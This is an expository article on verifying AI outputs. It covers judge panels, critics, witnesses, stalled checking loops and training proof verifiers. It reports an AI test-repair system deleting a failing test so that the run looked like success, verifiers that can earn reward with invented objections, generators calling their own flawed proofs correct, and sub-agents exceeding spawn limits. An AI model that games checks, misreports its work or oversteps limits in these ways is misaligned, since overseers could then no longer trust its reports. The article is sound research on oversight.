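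A stronger veto might not have improved the panel, though. Ji tried eight versions of the roles' instructions on 120 claims, and the panel got 49 of the claims wrong under every version. In 40 of those 49 cases it rejected a supported claim, and a veto can only add to errors of that kind. The best rewrite of the instructions corrected seven errors, all by giving a verdict where the original panel had abstained.

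When the three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat discussed the claims, their second-round arguments were mostly close to what they had already said. The panel's accuracy was between 4.4 points lower and 8.5 points higher than a single judge's, depending on the claims. But the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the comparison can't show whether three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat are more accurate than one.

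### A critic that remembers earlier drafts

A critic that has followed a proof through several drafts may accept it too easily once the writer has answered its objections. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research mathematics that guards against this. One instance of GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof, and another criticises it. The critic keeps its conversation history so that it can follow the revisions, but the system resets the critic every three rounds. If a critic with a history accepts the proof, a fresh critic must also accept it before the system treats the problem as solved.

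The researchers entered ProofCouncil in FirstProof, a challenge of ten research problems with no public solutions. Referees judged six of its proofs correct or needing only minor revisions, the best result of any team. Connection failures left one problem without an answer.

On problem 10, the critic with a history accepted seven versions of the proof, and a fresh critic rejected all of them. The referees agreed with the fresh critic, judging the proof to be partial progress that needed major revisions. Both critics were the same model, so the history most likely explains the difference, though this is only one problem.

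On problem 8, a critic accepted a wrong proof that depended on a technical claim the cited papers didn't establish. The researchers later gave the proof to GPT-5.5-Pro again in a fresh session. It partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it recommended major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that nobody had proved the central claim. The model needed this outside information to judge how serious the gap was.

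On problem 3, the critic rejected every version of the proof. ProofCouncil submitted one anyway, and the referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. If the critic had been able to veto submissions, the system would have solved five problems instead of six.

A fresh critic may also miss that the author has misread the question, since both may read it the same way. When Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on open problems from other mathematicians, 2 of the 21 outputs that the mathematicians reviewed solved an easier problem than the intended one. ProofCouncil was also expensive, using about $350 of computation per FirstProof problem. Single requests to GPT-5.5-Pro cost about $12 each and solved four of the nine problems that the researchers compared.

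For ordinary reviews, the evidence for using a new session is weaker. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argued that a model should review its work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. In the later study, the advantage over a single review in the original session was no longer significant after Song excluded one run of doubtful origin. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure combining catch rate and precision, and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1%. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a new one. The main danger may therefore be that a reviewer builds on its own earlier reviews, as the critic with a history did in ProofCouncil.

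### Checkers that see the same evidence

Even different models in fresh sessions will make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading evidence. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that reads this can easily conclude that only 20 exist, and a checker that compares the agent's answer with the tool's output will find that they match.

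Jeffries wrote a false answer for each of 40 such cases and showed it to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model judged the same answer twice, once with the misleading tool output and once with a clearer version. In the example, the clearer version labelled the results as the first 20 of 4,772 documents. Thirty of the cases concerned result totals, how much text the tool had searched, or page numbers that were only estimates, with ten cases of each kind. In these, the three models accepted the false answer all 90 times with the misleading wording and rejected it all 90 times with the clearer wording. Their agreement came entirely from the text they had all read, although agreement between three companies' models would normally look like strong evidence.

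Clearer wording hardly helped in the other ten cases, where an agent could confuse a document's number with a scanned page's number. The models accepted the false answer 18 times out of 30 with the original wording and 14 times with the clearer wording. Jeffries concludes that the software itself has to keep the two kinds of number apart.

The instructions asked only whether the tool's output supported the answer, so the models weren't simply careless. In a further test, Jeffries collected two verdicts on each of 46 false answers that agents had actually written.

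| Question to the checker | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 accepted | 56 of 92 accepted |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 accepted | 0 of 92 accepted |

The checkers therefore needed both the missing facts and a question that made those facts relevant. A second checker with its own access to the archive would probably add more than a third or fourth model reading the same output. The study doesn't show how common such faults are, because Jeffries chose cases from known faults in one system. Some of the clearer wordings also included instructions about what not to claim, so the added facts alone don't explain their effect.

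### Objections that a weaker judge can check

Adding checkers produces more objections, and someone has to decide which are justified. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every critique should come with a witness, a specific piece of evidence that a judge can check by reading a short excerpt. The witness could be a counterexample, a failed test or a wrong step in a calculation. Someone who can't follow a 50-page proof may still be able to check that a particular number contradicts one of its claims.

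If an answer is too unclear to check, the critic names a specific gap as the witness, such as a major claim without a justification. A critic can also object to the question itself by giving two incompatible readings of it. Such an objection might have exposed the easier problems that ProofCouncil solved.

A judge that checks witnesses can prevent many of the false rejections caused by combining vetoes. Suppose a judge reviews objections from the three independent checkers in the first table, upholding 95% of justified objections and 10% of unjustified ones. Each checker's false rejections then fall from 10% to 1%, and the panel's fall from 27% to 3%. The panel still catches 98.6% of errors, down from 99.2%. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are also independent. A judge that shares the checkers' blind spots would do less well.

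Marro and colleagues had eight models write 352 mathematics questions, answer one another's questions and criticise the answers. Other models judged the disputed critiques, and people decided when those judges weren't unanimous. When the researchers replaced the people with one model at a time, the rankings of the eight models hardly changed (a correlation of at least 0.98), even when the judge was GPT-3.5, the worst of the eight at answering the questions. Checking a witness seems to take much less ability than solving the problem, although a ranking can stay the same when some individual verdicts are wrong.

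An answer that survives such criticism may still be wrong, because the critics can miss errors. The method can also reject a correct answer if a complaint about a gap in its explanation is upheld. It suits mathematics and code better than questions of taste or policy, where there may be no short proof that an answer is wrong.

*Maestro* (2026), a system for writing machine-checked proofs, has a judge that certifies a statement as false only if the witness is a compiled proof of its negation or a compiled counterexample. The judge can also reject a proposed counterexample that violates the statement's assumptions. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, the verdict is "inconclusive".

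### Critics that adopt the author's framing or invent objections

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how weaker models judge such objections. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions when given only the proposer's defence.

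The critics' error rates below are calculated from the published counts. The fourth column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own. The last column gives the critic's effect on a score that gives equal weight to verdicts on right and wrong solutions.

| Critic and judge | Wrong solutions endorsed | Correct solutions rejected | Judge checked for itself | Change in judge's score |
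|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 22% | 1% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 51% | 3% | 100% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 27% | 5% | 98% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 53% | 4% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 37% | 16% | 53% | −0.2 |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings, though the gain for the larger Qwen models was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic took part. For gpt-oss, checking fell from 82% to 31%. These differences plausibly explain when a critic helps, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

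Critics endorsed wrong solutions far more often than they objected to correct ones. In 85% to 100% of the endorsements reviewed, the critic had adopted the author's framing, checking the solution against the author's own rule or breakdown of the problem instead of against the task. A critic in a fresh session can make this mistake too, because it still reads the author's answer. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts to produce these figures, and no person has checked a sample of its labels.

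Invented objections made up 0.8% to 1.7% of all verdicts on the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on the programming problems. A puzzle comes with several worked examples, which quickly expose an invented rule, whereas a false account of what a program does can look convincing. In one case, a critic traced a correct program but left out a line that lowers a counter, so it predicted the wrong output. The program's author pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same trace.

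Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for offering checks that could prove the critic wrong, rather than for disagreeing. One problem was to construct a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes must have a sum of at least 5, while the program allowed sums of 3 and 4. The judge had approved the program without a critique, but after seeing this one, it worked through a test of its own and rejected the program.

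Debate after the critic's opening statement added little. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges gave the same verdict after that statement as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

A good witness doesn't help if the judge doesn't check it. In another case, a critic correctly flagged that a program failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge's reply cited a special rule for zero that the program didn't have, and the judge approved the program with 99% confidence. Running that program on zero would have exposed the judge's mistake, just as running the program with the counter would have exposed the critic's. When an objection can't be tested by running code, one option is to train a model to check it.

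## When a checking loop never accepts anything

Adding critics, giving each one a veto and treating every error as a non-approval all make it harder for wrong work to pass. Together, they can cause a stall, in which no work ever passes while the generator and checker keep running and costs keep rising.

### Four causes that look alike

The task may be too hard for the generator, in which case the rejections are correct. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes and checks proofs on 18 research problems proposed by mathematicians. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the checker accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and the mathematicians confirmed all 17. A checker that rejects 92% of proofs may therefore be working well.

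The checker may also reject correct work, as the all-reject checkers in *VerifierBench* did. Sometimes the reason is trivial. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps and has language models judge each one. When the system rewrote Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, a judge rejected a step for shortening the label "Assumption H (for contradiction)" to "Assumption H".

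A third possibility is that the checker finds a new fault every time. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 texts with five planted errors each. The first review found 2.6 of the planted errors per text and reported 5.2 faults that matched none of them. A second round, in which the reviewer also saw answers from the author, added 0.37 planted errors and 3.24 unmatched faults. Some of the unmatched faults may have been real. But if a review makes 5.2 false complaints on average, and the number varies at random, only about one review in 190 has none, so a loop that waits for one would almost never end, even on a perfect text.

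Finally, the system may record a technical failure as a rejection. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, ran Theoria on smaller open models. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems, 12 attempts crashed and 88 finished. In 52 of the 88, the model that rewrites answers as steps never produced a valid chain, yet the system could record the same "decline" as when a judge finds an error. Making the judges more lenient would not have helped in these cases, because the answers never reached them. In a separate comparison, replacing only the rewriting model raised the share of certified answers from 14.5% to 30%, though the two tests used different initial answers, so the new model may not explain the whole gain.

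Each of these causes produces a growing number of attempts and no acceptances, so an operator can't tell them apart from those counts alone. Reading the rejections helps somewhat, and submitting a known correct answer to the checker helps more.

| Cause | What the rejections tend to look like | Would a known correct answer pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Task beyond the generator | Specific objections that hold up when someone checks them | Yes |
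| Checker rejects correct work | The same objection after every revision | No |
| Checker always finds a new fault | A different and often smaller objection each round | Rarely |
| Technical failure | No reasons, or an error message | Not while the fault lasts |

The signs in the middle column are only rough guides. A repeated objection can also mean that the generator has not addressed it. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for reviewing telescope proposals, sometimes produced revisions nearly identical to the previous draft, and its reviewer sometimes repeated comments.

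A long run of rejections can be suspicious if the checker is known to accept some wrong answers. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers has a 99.5% chance of accepting at least one of 50 independent wrong answers. If it rejects all 50, its behavior has probably changed since testing. This test is weaker when the 50 attempts are revisions of one answer, since the checker may reject them all for the same reason.

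### Three models that had to agree

*Viva La Vida*, published in October 2026, documents a stall. Researchers at Berkeley built a system to look for a proof that would settle an open problem about codes. In these codes, two people exchange bits so that one can learn the other's message, while an adversary erases some of them. The problem is to find the largest share of erasures that such a code can survive, which is known to lie between 3/5 and 2/3. Little of the relevant mathematics exists in a form that a proof assistant can check, so language models had to judge the proofs.

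One model wrote an attempt, and a second decided only whether the attempt claimed to be complete. If it did, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed it, and all three had to approve. The system was fail-closed, so it stored a crash or an unreadable reply as "approved: false", the same value it used for a rejection. The researchers ran the system three times, with a different model writing the proofs each time. The runs took 187 hours and cost $5,694. Of 37 attempts, 12 reached the reviewers, whose verdicts follow from the published counts:

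| Reviewer | Approved | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

In eight cases the system got no readable reply from Claude, and in two the call ended in an error, so no proof could have passed in any of the ten. The runs ended normally without any warning, and the stored result looked like a unanimous rejection.

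Each rule is reasonable alone. A fail-closed rule keeps unchecked proofs out and, with a single checker that fails at random, requires only an occasional extra attempt. A unanimity rule guards against one lenient reviewer. Together, they let any one broken reviewer block every proof. If each of three reviewers failed independently on 10% of calls, 27% of correct proofs would fail for technical reasons alone. With Claude's failure rate, at least 83% would.

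The failures didn't change any of the 12 results, because GPT rejected every attempt and none would have passed even if Claude had approved them all. But a correct proof would also have been rejected in 10 of the 12 cases, and only someone who read the reasons stored with each review would have known why.

The strict rule also very probably prevented three false announcements. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected, all claiming that the answer is 2/3, and described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution to an open problem each time. No expert examined the three attempts, but they were unlikely to be correct because the researchers report no progress on the problem.

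The researchers credit the disagreement between models, not the unanimity rule, with blocking these approvals. Their counts support this, because a rule requiring two approvals out of three would also have blocked them. Claude gave a verdict only twice, so in at least one of the three cases only GPT rejected the attempt. If the system had ignored missing verdicts and taken a majority of the rest, that case would have been a tie. The study can't show that a second model was necessary, because the researchers never tested whether a second review by Gemini would have caught the same attempts.

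The evidence is limited to 12 reviewed attempts at one problem, with one prompt for each role. The researchers don't know why Claude's replies failed, though they suspect the program couldn't extract a verdict from long, reasoned answers.

### Objections stored as facts

The stall also affected what the system stored. After each attempt, a model extracted lemmas (small results that a later proof might use) from the attempt and its reviews, and added them to a library shared by all three runs. The model was supposed to keep only statements that the text both made and proved. Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 69 came from proof attempts and 24 from reviews.

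*Viva La Vida* reports that 10 of its 36 reviews contained no verdict and 3 were approvals. It still describes every review as a refutation, because the system rejected every attempt, but a few of the 24 lemmas may come from approvals. The published examples look like pieces of refutations. One is that a certain equation gives 4/9, "not 5/8", which a reviewer had written to show that a proof's arithmetic was wrong. The library stored it as a result, with no indication to later provers that it belonged to a failed argument. Other stored lemmas were true but useless, such as the observation that a particular expression equals 2/3 and is therefore greater than 3/5.

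Of the 1,469 answers the proof-writing models got from the library, 174 cited at least one lemma from a review. Of those 174, 168 went to the run in which GPT wrote the proofs. None of that run's own attempts reached the reviewers, so the review lemmas it received all came from other runs.

The extraction step handled bad proofs much better. The library also held eight attempts from an earlier test in which the researchers had told the model to invent an argument and claim success. The system extracted an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of these, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. The extraction rule works badly for reviews because a reviewer often assumes a claim to refute it, and a statement that holds only under that assumption can look proved.

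None of this shows that the stored lemmas did any harm. Testing that would require comparing these runs with ones that leave the lemmas out. The lemmas from proof attempts were also unverified. The simplest remedy is to stop extracting lemmas from reviews, but that would lose any real insights they contain. Labelling each lemma with the argument it helped to refute would keep those insights, but this only helps if later models use the label.

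### Separating errors from rejections

A system can avoid a hidden stall by labelling missing verdicts separately. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of language-model judges, records each call as a verdict, a refusal or malformed output. However, AI companies mark refusals differently, so a program that recognizes only one company's marker would miss the others' refusals. *MECA* (2026), a system that constructs mathematical conjectures, classifies them as proved, refuted or unresolved and records engineering failures separately.

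Judges also need a verdict for proofs they can't decide. Reviewers in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) can call a proof "inconclusive", but not just because it is difficult. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), by contrast, the checker rejects a proof after resuming work five times in a row without progress, so a rejection can mean either that it found a flaw or that it stopped making progress.

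Abstentions and false rejections need different repairs. When *VeriFin* (2026), a checker of financial claims, abstained, the source sometimes contained the numbers it needed, but the checker had failed to connect them to the question. One of its false rejections occurred because it had compared a correct answer about 2025 with figures for 2026.

If a system labels missing verdicts separately from rejections, it can stay fail-closed and still raise an alarm. A missing verdict approves nothing, but the system can rerun that reviewer and, if the reviewer keeps failing, stop and alert someone. This adds some delay and requires a person to respond. Operators may also be tempted to continue without the broken reviewer, which would remove whatever protection it provided.

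### Testing the checker on correct work

Testing Claude on a few proofs known to be correct would have exposed the fault in *Viva La Vida*. If Claude failed on these tests as often as it did in the runs, three proofs would have revealed the fault 99.5% of the time. Rarer faults take more tests. A team needs 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one call in ten, so it also has to watch for missing verdicts during the run.

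The test answer should go through the whole system. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, testing only the judges would have missed the failures in rewriting. The test answer should also resemble the real work, because a short textbook proof might not trigger a fault that appears only with long replies. A few test answers are not enough to rule out frequent false rejections. Saldivar and Slivinski's system ultimately rejected none of the six correct proofs in one test, but that result is still compatible with a false rejection rate of nearly 40%.

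If correct work fails because of trivial objections, a second model can review the rejections. In Theoria, judges must list every objection separately, and a "pedantry filter" overrules them only if all the objections are trivial. The filter overruled the complaint about the label in Euclid's proof. Such a filter can also dismiss a real error, so a team that adds one should test the system again on faulty answers.

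### Retry limits

A limit on retries guarantees that a loop ends, but *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee the work converges on a good result. A low limit also loses answers that a few more attempts would have found. *SciDER* (2026), an AI research assistant, allows two retries by default to end what its paper calls "pathological reject cycles". An answer from the generator in the case for a veto passes the less strict checker 96% of the time within ten attempts, but only 47% of the time within two.

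The right limit on rounds depends on how quickly revisions usually succeed. In *CAF-Gen* (2026), where one model maps the structure of arguments and another reviews the maps, revision raised the acceptance rate from 35% to 91% in an average of 2.35 rounds. A similar loop still running after ten rounds has probably stalled, though research proofs may need many more rounds.

An and colleagues use different limits for different failures. If the plan of a proof is sound but the execution is faulty, the system retries the same plan up to a set limit. It can then revise the plan, and after that start over with a new approach. With their example limits of three proofs per version of a plan, two versions per approach and three approaches, a problem gets at most 18 attempts. This avoids using all 18 on a hopeless plan, but a model has to diagnose each failure and may abandon a good plan too soon.

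*AstroReview* instead ends the loop when the new draft is almost the same as the last one and the reviewer's score has stopped changing. It requires both signs of stalled progress because either can occur by chance.

Limits can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Viva La Vida*, a model writing a proof was allowed to start copies of itself to work on parts of the proof, up to five levels deep. The limit worked for GPT, but Claude reached level 8 and Gemini level 108. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a system that repairs software tests with up to 16 retries. Over several cycles, one family of tests produced 113 failure reports in a row and no test that could run, because the retry count restarted with each cycle. Another test kept failing until the system deleted it on the seventh retry, which looked like success. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026)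 recommends naming every way a loop can end and never counting an error as a success.

### Asking a person, or releasing the answer unverified

When the retries run out, the system can pass the case to a person. *PaperJury* (2026), which reviews and revises scientific papers, has a separate category for problems that only the author can resolve. The person needs to see the attempts and the objections, and should know which reviewers gave no verdict. Reviewing the case takes expert time, which the system was often meant to save. In the Berkeley runs, though, an expert would have had only 12 attempts to read and could have started with the three that the models disagreed on.

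The system can also release the answer marked as unverified. Whether this is better than withholding it depends partly on how many rejected answers are right. Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level questions. It certified 105 answers and declined 80, but the original answers to 58 of those 80 questions were correct. Withholding all 80 would therefore stop 22 wrong answers and lose 58 right ones. If readers ignore the label, releasing the answers does more good than harm unless a wrong answer does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. The label should help if readers take it as a warning.

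Releasing unverified work makes less sense when little of it is likely to be right. ProofCouncil submitted a proof that its critic had always rejected to expert referees, and the proof was correct. But publishing 12 unverified solutions to one open problem would mostly waste other mathematicians' time.

### A stopping rule with an error guarantee

A loop that keeps retrying may also end by accepting something wrong, which Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee doesn't cover. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, October 2026) presents a procedure that allows for repeated attempts.

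The procedure makes no assumptions about the generator, which may learn from every earlier score and even exploit the checker's weaknesses. The checker's scores needn't be accurate, although poor scores lead to fewer acceptances. The data requirements are more demanding. The procedure needs complete past runs in which a slower, more reliable test has labelled every proposal as right or wrong, and the new run must come from the same source as the past ones.

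For each new proposal, the procedure looks at the checker's most recent scores. From the past runs, it estimates L, how many times likelier those scores would be for a correct proposal than for a wrong one. It then compares the new proposal with the m wrong proposals from the same round of past runs:

E = (m + 1) × L / (L + the sum of L over the m wrong proposals)

Suppose 199 past wrong proposals have values of L that add up to 70, and the new proposal has an L of 30. Then E is 200 × 30/100, or 60. If the new proposal is also wrong, nothing distinguishes it from the other 199, so its L is on average 1/200 of the total and E averages 1. At most one wrong proposal in 60 can therefore be expected to reach an E of 60.

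The procedure gives each round a share g of the error allowance α, with the shares adding up to 1. It accepts a group of k proposals if each has an E of at least 1/(αgk). With a 10% allowance spread evenly over 30 rounds, a single proposal needs an E of at least 300, while two accepted together need at least 150 each.

A wrong proposal in an accepted group of k adds 1/k to the share of wrong answers, and the acceptance rule limits 1/k to at most αgE. Since E averages at most 1 for wrong proposals, each round adds at most αg to the expected share, and all the rounds together add at most α. This proof of the guarantee doesn't require the rounds to be independent, so the generator can adapt freely.

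This rule can cause a stall. E can never exceed m + 1, so with 199 past wrong proposals, no proposal could reach 300. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to determine how far they can lower the bar. They choose the loosest setting that they can show keeps the expected error within the allowance, whatever happens in the new run. If no setting meets this condition, the procedure accepts nothing. It also returns nothing if a run reaches its last round without a qualifying proposal.

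A run that accepts nothing counts as having no wrong answers, so the guaranteed error level can understate how often accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a system stops at its first accepted answer, is guaranteed to accept a wrong answer in at most 10% of runs, and accepts something in only 20% of runs. Up to half of the answers it accepts could then be wrong. A team should therefore report how often the loop accepts anything, along with the guaranteed error level.

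In a simulation where high scores became increasingly misleading over 50 rounds, the average share of wrong answers was 8.2%, below the 10% allowance. The researchers also tried the procedure on protein design, with a quick structure-prediction model as the checker and the slower AlphaFold 3 as the reliable test. They used 300 labelled runs for each of two generators. With larger allowances, the procedure returned more designs and more errors. AlphaFold 3 is itself a model, so these results don't show how many of the designs would work in a laboratory.

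Collecting such data is practical when a reliable test exists but costs too much to run on every proposal. A team would need new labelled runs after changing the generator or the kind of task. An open problem like the one in *Viva La Vida* has no past runs with proofs already labelled correct or incorrect, so the procedure has nothing to learn from.

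## Whether checking makes a system more reliable over time

Filtering out false claims doesn't change the generator, so it will keep writing much the same false claims, and the output improves only while the checker is running. Checking can have a more lasting effect if it changes what the generator writes later, either because developers train the generator on the checker's verdicts or because the generator is given checked work to imitate.

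Such changes can go in either direction. Suppose 30% of a generator's answers are correct, 60% are obviously wrong and 10% are wrong but convincing. The checker accepts 90% of the correct answers, none of the obvious errors and all of the convincing ones. If the checker is used only as a filter, 73% of the accepted answers are correct, and this doesn't change over time. Now suppose developers retrain the generator on the accepted answers and it learns to produce the same mix. After one round, 73% of the generator's answers are correct without any filter. But the checker still accepts convincing errors slightly more often than correct answers, so each further round increases the share of convincing errors. After ten rounds, 51% of the generator's answers are correct, and after twenty, 27%.

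### Two ways to train on verdicts

The simpler way to improve the generator is to train it to imitate the outputs that pass the checker. Rao and colleagues did this with mathematics solutions and found that allowing more attempts per problem let more wrong solutions into the training data.

The other way is reinforcement learning. The generator writes several answers to each question, the checker's verdict on each becomes a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. In the common version that Gupta and Joshi describe, each answer's score depends on the rest of its group:

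(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, and two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each passing answer then scores +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the generator learns nothing from that question. The generator therefore can't learn anything about a task if the checker rejects every answer on it.

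Rejections can be useful in training even when no answers are rewarded. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on 7,500 mathematics problems, either only rewarding correct answers or only penalising wrong ones. With penalties alone, the models became more likely to solve a problem, whether they had one attempt or many. With rewards alone, one of the models solved more problems on the first attempt, but when given more than eight attempts it solved fewer than before training, because its answers had become too similar.

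Penalizing a wrong answer moves probability to the model's other candidate answers, roughly in proportion to how likely they already were. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 6 a probability of 50%, the right answer 4 a probability of 30%, and the wrong answer 2 a probability of 20%. If training cuts the probability of 6 to 20%, then 4 rises to 48% and 2 to 32%. This helps only if the right answer was already among the likelier candidates. As in revision, rejection can't supply an answer the model doesn't know. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that penalties alone worked well where a model was already strong, but that rewarding correct answers worked better on logic tasks where it was weak.

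### Training a checker to give real objections

A program can check a numerical answer against a reference, but a written proof has no such reference. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that trains a language model to check proofs and then uses its verdicts to train a model that writes them. The team began with 17,503 competition problems and had experts score a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

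The verifier had to list a proof's problems and then predict the experts' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so predicting 0.5 for a proof the experts scored 0 received half the full reward. This reward had a serious fault, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, justify it with an invented problem, and still receive the full reward.

To fix this, the researchers also had experts grade the verifier's critiques, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It assesses whether the problems described in a critique exist and justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with an invented objection earned little or nothing. The average grade for critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But those grades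 came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so the rise is weak evidence that experts would find the critiques better.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea separately in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a checker in stages to assess university-level proofs and measured its verdicts against experts' on 94 proofs it hadn't seen.

| Stage | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
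|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76% | 52% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 66% | 67% |
| Reward for the right reasons as well | 66% | 72% |
| More difficult proofs, mostly flawed | 57% | 80% |
| Correct proofs added | 81% | 77% |
| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 79% | 85% |

Rewarding the reasons raised the rejection rate for flawed proofs by 5 percentage points without lowering the acceptance rate for valid ones. With so few proofs, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the DeepSeek result.

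Training can easily change a checker's strictness, as the next two stages show. The researchers chose difficult proofs for the experts to label, and most were flawed. Training on them made the checker reject more proofs, both correct and flawed. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs, and also trained the checker on about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models judged correct. A team that retrains a checker mainly on the errors it missed could make it much too strict in the same way.

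### Training the proof writer

Shao and colleagues used the verifier's score as the reward for a proof generator. They found that a generator assessing its own proof in the same response tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the self-assessment. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, a worthless proof with its flaws accurately described earns 0.24, and a worthless proof described as perfect earns 0.

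As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Experts labelled these at first. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure took over:

1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of a proof.
2. If a critique reports a problem, the meta-verifier examines that critique several times. The critique counts as valid if most of these examinations confirm it.
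3. The procedure looks at the critiques that give the proof its lowest score. If enough of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no critique reports a genuine problem, the proof gets a label of 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

The procedure relies on objections being easier to confirm than to find, much like the witnesses that Marro and colleagues propose. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure. The main risk is in the last step. If a proof has a flaw that the verifier can't detect, more critiques won't help. The proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of flaw. The next generator is likely to have the same weakness, because it starts each round as a copy of the newly trained verifier.

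### Sixty-four checks and two kinds of grader

The best-known results also rely on a long search while the finished model solves a problem. The search starts with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. Each round keeps the 64 best-scoring proofs, pairs each with eight critiques, and has the model write a revised proof for every pair. The search stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if one proof passes all 64 of its checks.

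This rule filters proofs and plays no part in training. If each check had an independent 10% chance of detecting a certain flaw, a proof with that flaw would pass all 64 only about once in 850 times. If no check can detect the flaw, the proof passes every time. The rule also requires that checks rarely fault correct proofs. If each check wrongly faults a correct proof 1% of the time, the proof has a 53% chance of passing all 64, and at 5% the chance falls to 4%.

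Experts graded some of the published results, and the system's own verifier graded the rest.

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, part of another |
| Putnam competition 2024 | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's DeepThink on the easier half, close to it on the harder half |
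| 91 problems written for the study | Own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject |
| 31 problems proposed for the 2024 Olympiad | Own verifier | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs up to seven times |

The generator had trained to get high scores from an earlier version of this verifier, so the last two results are weak evidence of whether its proofs are correct. The experts' grades are much stronger evidence, and they show that a system can learn to write very good proofs mainly from the verdicts of an imperfect language model. They don't show how much each round of training contributed, because the experts graded the final model, which also used the long search on the three competitions.

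A later system gives a better comparison. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with largely the same reward, but without the part for self-assessment. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 graded both the original and trained models' proofs on 30 difficult problems. The original model scored 162 of 210 points, and the trained model scored 180. Each model checked and revised its own proofs, so some of the gain may come from better checking.

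At the 2026 Olympiad, official graders gave the full Nemotron system 30 of 42 points, just enough for a gold medal. Its own verifier and the jury of models from three other companies both put the score at about 32. The whole difference came from two problems that the official graders scored at one point each. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that the jury can overrate the same proofs as the verifier, so a team that wants to know whether training has worked still needs some human grades.

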